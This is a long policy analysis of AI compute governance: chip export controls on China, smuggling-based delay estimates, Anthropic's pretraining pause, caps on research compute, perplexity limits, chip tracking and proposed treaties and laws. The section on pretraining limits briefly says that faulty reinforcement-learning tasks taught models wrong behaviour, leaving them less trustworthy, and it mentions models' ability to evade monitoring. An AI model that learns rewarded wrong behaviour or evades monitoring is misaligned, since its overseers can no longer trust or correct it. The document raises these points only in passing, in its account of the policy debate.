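Governments would still have authority over a company that moved its data centres into orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and operators need licences to launch and to use radio frequencies. Only a few countries can launch heavy payloads, so access to rockets is easier to restrict than access to land.

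### Limits on places and limits on chips

The record suggests that developers can get around limits on where they build by moving, but that this is harder when the limit covers a larger area. A town's ban on data centres delays a large developer by months at most if it has other sites ready, and perhaps by a year or two if it does not. A national ban would be much harder to avoid. In BloombergNEF's scenario based on chip sales, the United States gets 64 per cent of new AI capacity, so if it banned new data centres, the rest of the world would have to build almost three times as much as planned to absorb it all. Even with Gulf money, that would take years. The record gives less support to the idea that limits on chips still apply wherever the hardware goes.

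The second half is true only where the rule covers what people do with the chip. The Gulf licences worked as intended, at least at first, because exporters had to apply before shipping anything. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in Johor until the November 2026 rule closed much of that gap, while the data centres stayed where they were. Officials could not enforce the limit on smuggled chips once they lost track of them. A limit on American chips does not apply to Huawei's, which could matter in the Gulf and South-East Asia once Huawei makes enough to export.

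Washington could pause data centre construction at home and refuse export licences for chips that would replace the lost capacity abroad. Foreign governments could not easily undercut this policy while Nvidia dominates the chip market. But the administration is currently encouraging construction in the United States and has licensed chip exports to the Gulf, so its control over chips is helping data centres to spread.

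## Turning the leaks into an estimate of delay

The estimates of smuggling, renting and domestic production are all in chips, but an official deciding whether to keep a control needs to know how many months of delay it causes. Converting chips into months requires knowing how much a leak enlarges the stock of compute and how fast that stock grows.

### From chips to months

Suppose a country's stock of compute, S, grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it is S × g^t. Closing a leak would have left the country with a stock R times smaller, S / R. That smaller stock reaches S when g^t equals R. Solving for t gives the delay:

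delay in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. The median estimate of smuggling adds another 660,000, which brings the total to 1.86 million, or 1.55 times the legal and domestic part. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is ln(1.55) / ln(2.5) = 0.44 / 0.92, or 0.48 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Without the smuggled chips, China's compute would have been about six months behind where it was.

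A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every nine months, so losing half of it sets it back nine months, whatever its size. The same loss causes a longer delay if the stock grows more slowly. The table gives the delay in months for the median and for the ends of Epoch's 90 per cent range.

| Yearly growth of the stock | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
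| 1.5-fold | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| 2-fold | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 2.5-fold | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 4-fold | 2 | 4 | 7 |

China's chip stock is probably growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about four-fifths of domestic production, so Chinese factories should add about 1.1 million. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000. The stock would then grow from 1.86 million to about 3.4 million, or 1.85-fold, and the smuggled chips would be equal to eight or nine months of growth instead of six.

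The formula also treats all H100-equivalents as interchangeable. Huawei's Ascends make up more than 800,000 of the 1.2 million by Epoch's sales counts, but developers have struggled to train on them. That leaves perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents of legally bought Nvidia chips, about half as many as smugglers supplied. A company that can train only on Nvidia hardware would have lost more than a year without smuggling, even at 2.5-fold growth.

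The delay from closing one leak also depends on which others are still open. Chinese companies rent roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents abroad, which brings the total they can use to about 2.06 million. Ending the rentals alone would delay them by a little over one month. If smuggling had already ended, ending the rentals would delay them by two months, because the rented chips would be a larger share of the total they could use.

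National totals can understate how much a particular company depends on rented chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Losing those data centres might delay the two companies by far more than two months, unless they could take over chips from other users in China.

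### From compute to capability

A six-month delay in compute may set back what a developer's models can do by less than six months, because better methods also raise effective compute. If methods improve sixfold a year and chips grow 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Replacing g with 15 in the formula cuts the delay from losing the smuggled chips to two months.

That calculation assumes that the restricted developer gets new methods as fast as everyone else. Suppose instead that it has to find all its own, and that its progress depends on how many experiments it can run. If its compute is lower by a factor of 1.55 at every date, it always has the compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier. Its experiments, methods and models therefore all come six months late. So if Epoch's median is right, smuggling up to the end of 2025 brought Chinese capability forward by between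 two and six months. For a developer that copies most of its methods, the figure is closer to two months.

As AI systems do more of the research, the answer should move towards six. Parrack (2026), in the Forethought analysis *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a company with more chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

A control that removes a third of a developer's chips once delays it by a fixed number of months, whereas one that slows the growth of the stock causes a longer delay the further away the milestone is. Suppose a control halves the growth rate of compute in logarithmic terms, from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. If capability progress slows in proportion, a milestone that was four years away moves to eight years away, and one that was a year away moves to two.

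Whitfill and colleagues applied this reasoning to time horizons, using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, the slowdown delays AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for systems that succeed 80 per cent of the time, because more of the progress towards a harder milestone has to happen during the slow period.

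They checked one part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not claim that two families are decisive evidence.

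The forecast's dates are already outdated because they rely on the trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, and progress has sped up since. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips. It describes a leader with nobody to copy, so its delays are closer to an upper limit for a Chinese developer.

### Why a six-week pause costs three days

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January.

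The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will progress. In the group's model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure is small because Anthropic postponed the start of one training run and left almost everything else going. Its researchers kept running experiments, and the chips set aside for pretraining could do other work. Reinforcement learning can also continue on models that have already finished pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal to set common limits on how well models do in pretraining because it neglects reinforcement learning.

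The January run will also be better than the November run would have been. If methods improve sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes training about 23 per cent more efficient. Anthropic loses the new model's help with research for those six weeks, but its researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, Anthropic loses two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

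The same explanation accounts for the larger delays forecast for other measures. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model for AI research, so the wait would recur with every such model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a cap on the share of a company's compute that it may spend on making its models more capable.

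| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pretraining (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
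| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Runaway AI progress | 1 year |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent support. The cap has the largest effect because it takes chips away from research continuously. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities. Using the earlier formula with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.45, cutting that share to 15 per cent would leave about half of the company's research output.

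The dates in all these forecasts are much less certain than the delays. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed only a similar model's assumption about how fast AI improves at judging whether a research result has real value, and the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. The delays are more robust because each one compares two runs of the same forecasting model, and many errors affect both runs equally. They still depend on how much each new AI model speeds up research, which outsiders cannot measure well.

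A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, when it would be doing post-training anyway. If so, the pause caused no delay. Anthropic could answer this by publishing how much of its compute went to pretraining before and during the pause.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

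Forecasts of delay can be compared with how far Chinese models have trailed American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index and measures how long after an American model reaches a given score the first Chinese model matches it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks in May 2026. The questions in two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those two.

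Other analysts compare scores on a single date. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Amodei's comparison for DeepSeek V3 | January 2025 | 7–10 months |
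| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's scores | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 10–15 per cent on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's scores | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| China Daily's figure | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

Epoch AI and CAISI agree closely, which is good evidence that the gap was about seven or eight months in the spring of 2026. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules, but Epoch has no such connection. In November, Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

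The percentages are harder to interpret because the difference between the best models shrinks as they approach full marks on a test, even if the weaker one needs just as long to catch up. SPAR (2026), an AI-safety research programme, found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own scores averaged 5 points higher than independent ones, and that this excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Inflated scores therefore probably do not explain why Chinese models look close to American ones.

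The choice of tests might affect how far behind a Chinese model appears. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A developer can pick tests that suit its model, while government testers have no reason to.

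Figures for open models, whose weights anyone can download, only approximate figures for China. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. The leading models gained about 15 points a year from April 2024, and at that earlier pace an 8-point gap would have meant more than six months. So when the leaders speed up, the gap in months shrinks even if the gap in capability stays the same.

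### Why the gap does not prove that controls worked

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the difference in chips would suggest. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one, which is a lead of 29 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If both countries had the same methods, the lag in capability would be about ten months, and the measured lag is seven or eight. Chinese developers must therefore be getting almost all the useful methods, through publications, distillation or their own research. They may also concentrate their chips on fewer models, or do better on benchmarks than in real work.

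The nine-to-one ratio does not measure the effect of export controls alone, because Chinese developers also have less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, combined. Both would still have been far behind without any controls. Epoch's record of the gap starts in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it contains no earlier period for comparison.

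The delay due to controls is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. If China had received the 3 million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, its stock at the end of 2026 would be about 6.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.4 million, or 1.9 times as large. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, withholding those chips delays China's compute by eight months. The delay in capability is just under three months if methods are shared, and the full eight if they are not. Part of this delay is due to Beijing's own discouragement of purchases, since China might have refused many of the chips.

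Efficiency complicates the comparison further. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say that distillation is not the only reason the gap has narrowed. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If scarcity pushed Chinese companies to find those savings, the controls partly offset their own effect, but if the companies would have found them anyway, the gap would be smaller still without the controls.

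### The dispute and who is in it

Anthropic argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese developers stay close only through talent, distillation and loopholes in the chip rules. It says closing the loopholes could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants to maintain export controls even while companies slow down at home. Feith also defends the controls, especially the ban on EUV machines.

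The formula gives some support to Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At that ratio, the formula gives a lag of about 11 months if methods are shared and 31 months if China has to find all its own. A lead in Anthropic's range is therefore plausible only if fewer methods reach China as well as fewer chips. Anthropic also asks for action against distillation, but nobody has a way to stop Chinese researchers from reading published papers.

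Anthropic also gains commercially from the policy. It competes with Chinese models, believes that Chinese companies copy its own, and has fewer rival bidders for chips because of the controls. Its argument is hard to test as it stands, because under it a wide gap would show that the controls work and a narrow one that they leak. Anthropic reports that Chinese executives name compute as their main constraint. That is useful evidence, but the executives may hope to persuade Washington to sell more chips or Beijing to provide more money.

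Nvidia takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Nvidia loses billions of dollars in sales when Washington tightens the rules, but critics who do not sell chips, including analysts at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, also argue that the controls leak or backfire.

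Leaking and backfiring are different failures, and the more the controls leak, the less they can backfire. If restricted Nvidia chips reached every Chinese buyer who wanted them, Huawei would have gained few customers from the controls. Prices support the critics' case about leaks for 2024 but not for the spring of 2026, because the premium on smuggled servers is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls still leak freely.

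The best evidence that controls backfire would be the comparison between stages of chip production described earlier. Critics who make this claim also need to show that any extra output exceeds the lost imports, and output is unlikely to exceed them before about 2030.

Supporters need cases in which a control affected one group of developers but not a similar one. The rental rule of November 2026 may provide one after its grace period ends on 17 February 2027. If compute is the main constraint, the Chinese companies that rent most abroad should fall behind those with chips at home over the following year. If both groups keep pace with the American leaders, either the rule was easy to avoid or rented compute mattered less than Anthropic believes. American companies could help by publishing how much distillation they detect, since a fall in distillation at the same time would make the result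 harder to interpret.

### Errors that distort an estimate

Some estimates of delay count capacity that is not yet available. Z.ai's data centre could hold 480,000 H100-equivalents, but it is probably still mostly empty. Adding its full capacity to China's stock at the end of 2025 would make China look three months further ahead. Reported wafer starts can mislead in the same way, because the finished chips arrive months later.

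Confusing a stock with a flow causes larger errors. Arrests can reduce new smuggling but don't remove the 660,000 H100-equivalents already in China. If smuggling had stopped on 1 January 2026, China would have ended the year with about 3 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.4 million. A year of perfect enforcement would therefore have caused a delay of two to three months, less than half of the six months estimated for the whole stock. The delay would keep growing for as long as smuggling would otherwise have continued, so an estimate should always give the date at which it applies.

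A lead over a rival is also different from the date at which a capability first appears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. Suppose a rule delays American models by six months and, as a result, Chinese models by four. The American lead shrinks by two months, so the rule fails by the standard of the export controls, which are meant to preserve that lead. But every capability arrives at least four months later, which gives more time for safety research. A tighter chip control could instead lengthen the lead by four months without delaying the first dangerous model at all.

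## Choosing and combining controls

A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival needs controls that the rival's developers will need years to get around, but if it wants to slow its own leading companies, it has to limit firms that can already buy the best chips. Officials could apply a control at any of the seven points below. The replacement times are rough and assume a rich developer with its government's support.

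| Point of control | Suppliers | Time to replace | How visible a breach is | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | One for EUV machines | Probably until after 2030 for China | Fairly high: large machines, few of them | ASML and the Dutch government |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three large makers | Two to four years | Low: small parts inside finished chips | South Korean and American memory makers |
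| Finished chips | Nvidia for most designs, TSMC for most production | Months by smuggling, years by domestic production | Low: investigators may find a quarter | Nvidia and its lawful customers |
| Cloud access | Three American giants and many small operators | Months | Medium: operators keep records but may not know the real customer | Operators in South-East Asia |
| Large sites | Thousands of local governments | Months to two years | High: satellites show construction | Developers, and towns that lose tax revenue |
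| Power | Three main turbine makers, over twenty engine makers | One to three years | High: permits and gas contracts | Developers |
| Model access | A handful of leading developers | Months, because open models follow closely | Low: copying resembles ordinary use | Developers and their customers |

Controls don't last longest where breaches are easiest to see. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a large data centre, but a developer who loses one site builds on another. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the best choice if they have to last ten years, but a poor one if they have to work by next spring, because they don't affect machines and chips already delivered. Controls on finished chips and cloud access work sooner, but developers also get around them sooner. Washington therefore has good reason to use both kinds, relying on the quicker controls until those on equipment take full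 effect.

Small groups need fewer chips every year to reach a given capability, and none of the seven controls does much to stop them. Restricting access to models comes closest, but it stops working once somebody publishes the weights.

### Keeping track of chips after the sale

Export rules apply most firmly at the moment of sale. Several proposals would extend them over a chip's working life. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-step scale and, where experts disagree about a mechanism, takes the more cautious rating. The most relevant are these:

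| Measure | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Officials count chips on site | Deployable now |
| Cloud billing records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Customer checks | Operators establish who owns and controls a customer | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Follows each chip by a unique number from factory to scrapyard | Near-term |
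| Location verification by software | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Remote off-switch | Disables a chip whose licence lapses | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Lets a large training run start only if several governments sign | Speculative |

A registry would have helped in the Megaspeed case because officials could have routinely compared the company's reported imports with Nvidia's count of the chips on site.

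Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The time this takes sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be congested, so the system needs servers near most of the world's large data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years, which is less than the American price of two B300 servers. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign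 the answers.

The method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so INF Tech's rented chips in Jakarta would have passed every test. The method also cannot recover the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in China.

Customer checks are meant to fill the first of those gaps, and one operator can easily carry them out. But a customer refused by one operator can go to another, or divide its work among several. Ansari describes a proposal for operators to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would work much better if operators shared the totals.

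Software can also help to tell AI training from other computing. In tests with cooperative users, classifiers identified training with 95 per cent accuracy. If 50 of every 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the classifiers misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, they would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half the alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who try to evade them.

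Metering is further off, since Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then about four more years before enough chips in use have meters. A programme that began in January 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and 2035. By then, in Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei will be making AI chips by the million, and it has no reason to include an American meter in them. Ansari concludes that the period when a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may last about as long as it takes to develop the most useful safeguards.

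These safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. A company dodging a reporting rule would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which chipmakers know how to protect. A state laboratory could take apart and alter a single chip, but doing that to thousands is hardly practical. Under the standard Ansari borrows from nuclear inspection, tampering should cost companies more than compliance, and tampering by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

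### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these measures compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The bill would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably check whether someone has diverted the chip.

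The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism. An earlier version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular on-site audits, regular certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, server-based location checks, or another method the Secretary approves. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of these would satisfy the committee's text. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because nuclear inspectors rely on short notice to stop people from moving things before an inspection. The objection is a good one, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that an inspector was shown dummy servers. Scheduled audits would add little to what BIS does now, while location checks could close much of the smuggling route for new chips.

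Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches". Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply, in an explainer of the same name, that the bill explicitly forbids them. The clause they quote only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring such a switch, and does not forbid one.

The industry's other objection is that the technology doesn't work yet. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill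 to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is consistent with Ansari's near-term rating.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include it and two others. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed all three bills. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the final text was due within days.

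The Blackwell ban would change little about what China can buy today, because current policy already blocks the sale of those chips. But it would prevent an administration from loosening the policy on its own, as this one did with the H20 and the H200. The Chip Security Act would work more slowly. If the President signs it in late December and Commerce uses the full year, smugglers working at their 2025 rate could move another 480,000 H100-equivalents into China before the requirement starts.

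### Slowing the leaders

Export controls do not constrain the leading American companies, so proposals to slow those companies limit what they do with compute they already have. Each proposal should be judged by what a company would do instead if the limit took effect.

#### A cap on research compute

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. They would then cap capability research at, for example, 15 per cent of compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute used for research falls from 64 per cent to 19, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51.

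They worry most that a company could do research on chips outside the audit or describe research as something else. Their site argues that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research might really be using 21. With the compute weight of 0.45 used earlier, it would get about 16 per cent more research output than the cap allows, which is a tolerable loss.

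Classifying work as capability research is harder than logging it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that matters. They acknowledge that the simplest robust definition counts everything an AI company does. They make exceptions so that companies can keep using compute for safety research and customers, but they would drop the narrower exceptions if auditors could not agree on them.

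The cap also limits a share of compute, so the amount it allows rises as a company's total grows. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, 15 per cent of it will equal 64 per cent of today's total after about 19 months. Serving more customers would bring in money for still more chips. Larsen and Dean expect the cap to cause a year's delay. They think this is probably not enough, and that governments should use that time to prepare something more durable.

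The audits may prove more useful than the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI short of switching off the chips needs audits, even a rule that never mentions compute, because a company can use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. The model doesn't test a large slowdown, because its regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed, so this result is little evidence against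 the cap.

#### A limit on pretraining loss

Loss, also expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example through a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.69 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if choosing between two equally likely ones.

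The measure doesn't depend on anyone guessing which dangerous skills to test for. Comparing companies takes some care, though, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two equally capable models each have a total error of 100 on a passage, one that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token and one that splits it into 130 scores 0.77. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and measuring error per character would do it.

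Kaplan at Anthropic welcomed the idea and raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

- Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.
- A company could make its loss figure worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

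The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a stronger model.

The third objection matters most for judging any control, because what companies do instead could be worse than what the control restricts. If a practice task in reinforcement learning rewards the wrong behaviour, the model learns that behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A company that could not start its next pretraining run would have spare chips and researchers for reinforcement learning, and might end up with a model that is nearly as capable but less trustworthy. In *The Case Against a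 Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Kaplan's warning that companies could also use the time to find better ways to train, and progress would then jump once the limit lifted.

Anthropic has some interest in the outcome, because a careless per-token comparison would put its models closest to the limit. But Kaplan's figures come largely from OpenAI's own data, and the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki already asks for "other measurements", and Kaplan wants developers to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

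Faster progress also leaves less time to agree on the monitoring milestone. On OpenAI's test, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, according to Cotra and Denain's fitted line. A limit set 0.05 below the newest model's log-perplexity would have left more than two years to reach agreement at the earlier pace, but would leave about four months at the recent one.

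#### Treaties and laws

The strictest proposals would cover every developer in the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., MIRI, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to register them. Sixteen H100s running at 35 per cent of peak speed would take about three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly six years to reach the ban threshold, so a single unregistered cluster could do little harm.

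Developers would shift to better methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run that stays within the ban's compute limit will match today's 10^26 FLOP models in a little over two and a half years. The proposal therefore also restricts research into methods, which is its weakest part because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips. Volunteers could also pool machines below the registration limit, the kind of evasion that Rahman's study for MIRI warns about. Each contributor to Covenant-72B had about 20 H100-equivalents and would have had to register, but most of the owners of ordinary graphics cards who trained Pluralis-8B would not.

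Under a treaty, each side would also need proof that the other was complying. Ansari finds that the most important mechanisms for this, such as metering, are the least mature. Inspectors could begin with site visits and electricity records, which work today but require a lot of staff.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress for regulating the leading developers directly. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company waiting for approval could still use the model internally, including for AI research, so such a rule would delay customers' access more than it delayed the next model.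 The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would regulate development more directly by putting government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, training a model to a given level would by then take about a fifteenth of the compute needed at enactment.

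Any of these limits would make export controls more important. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because of its ninefold lead in compute, and lists the failure of export controls as one of the main objections to that view.

### What it costs to use a lever

China has become better at retaliating. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By early June, some car factories in the United States and Europe had stopped production for lack of magnets.

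In the next round, Washington had to suspend a new control. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed a well-known gap. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth rules, covering even some foreign products with small amounts of Chinese material. After the two presidents met at the end of October, each side suspended its new rule for a year, the American one after six weeks in force.

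Someone judging a chip control should therefore also ask how long the other side's leverage will last. Japan still relied on China for most of its rare earths a decade after it began looking for other suppliers. Most estimates are that China will need less time than that to build its own AI chips in volume. Beijing has already denounced the three bills in the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

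A government that withholds chips also loses some of its leverage, because it can no longer threaten to withhold them and buyers who expect a cut-off look for other suppliers. In a model of export controls that Ansari cites, very strict regimes speed up the rival's own innovation and very lax ones leak, so a moderate regime with good enforcement does best. Supporters of location checks similarly argue that BIS could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went.

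Changes in American export controls make planning harder for allies, even those that agree with the aim. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese companies trying to plan while the White House relaxes controls and Congress tries to tighten them. It predicts that more countries will build AI systems that no single government controls. An American remote off-switch would give them a much stronger reason to do so, because it could stop a foreign data centre. The international nuclear inspectorate, by contrast, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors.

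### Layers and shared failures

Chatham House recommends layering restrictions, arguing that a developer would find it much harder to get around three than one. Whether this is true depends on why each restriction fails.

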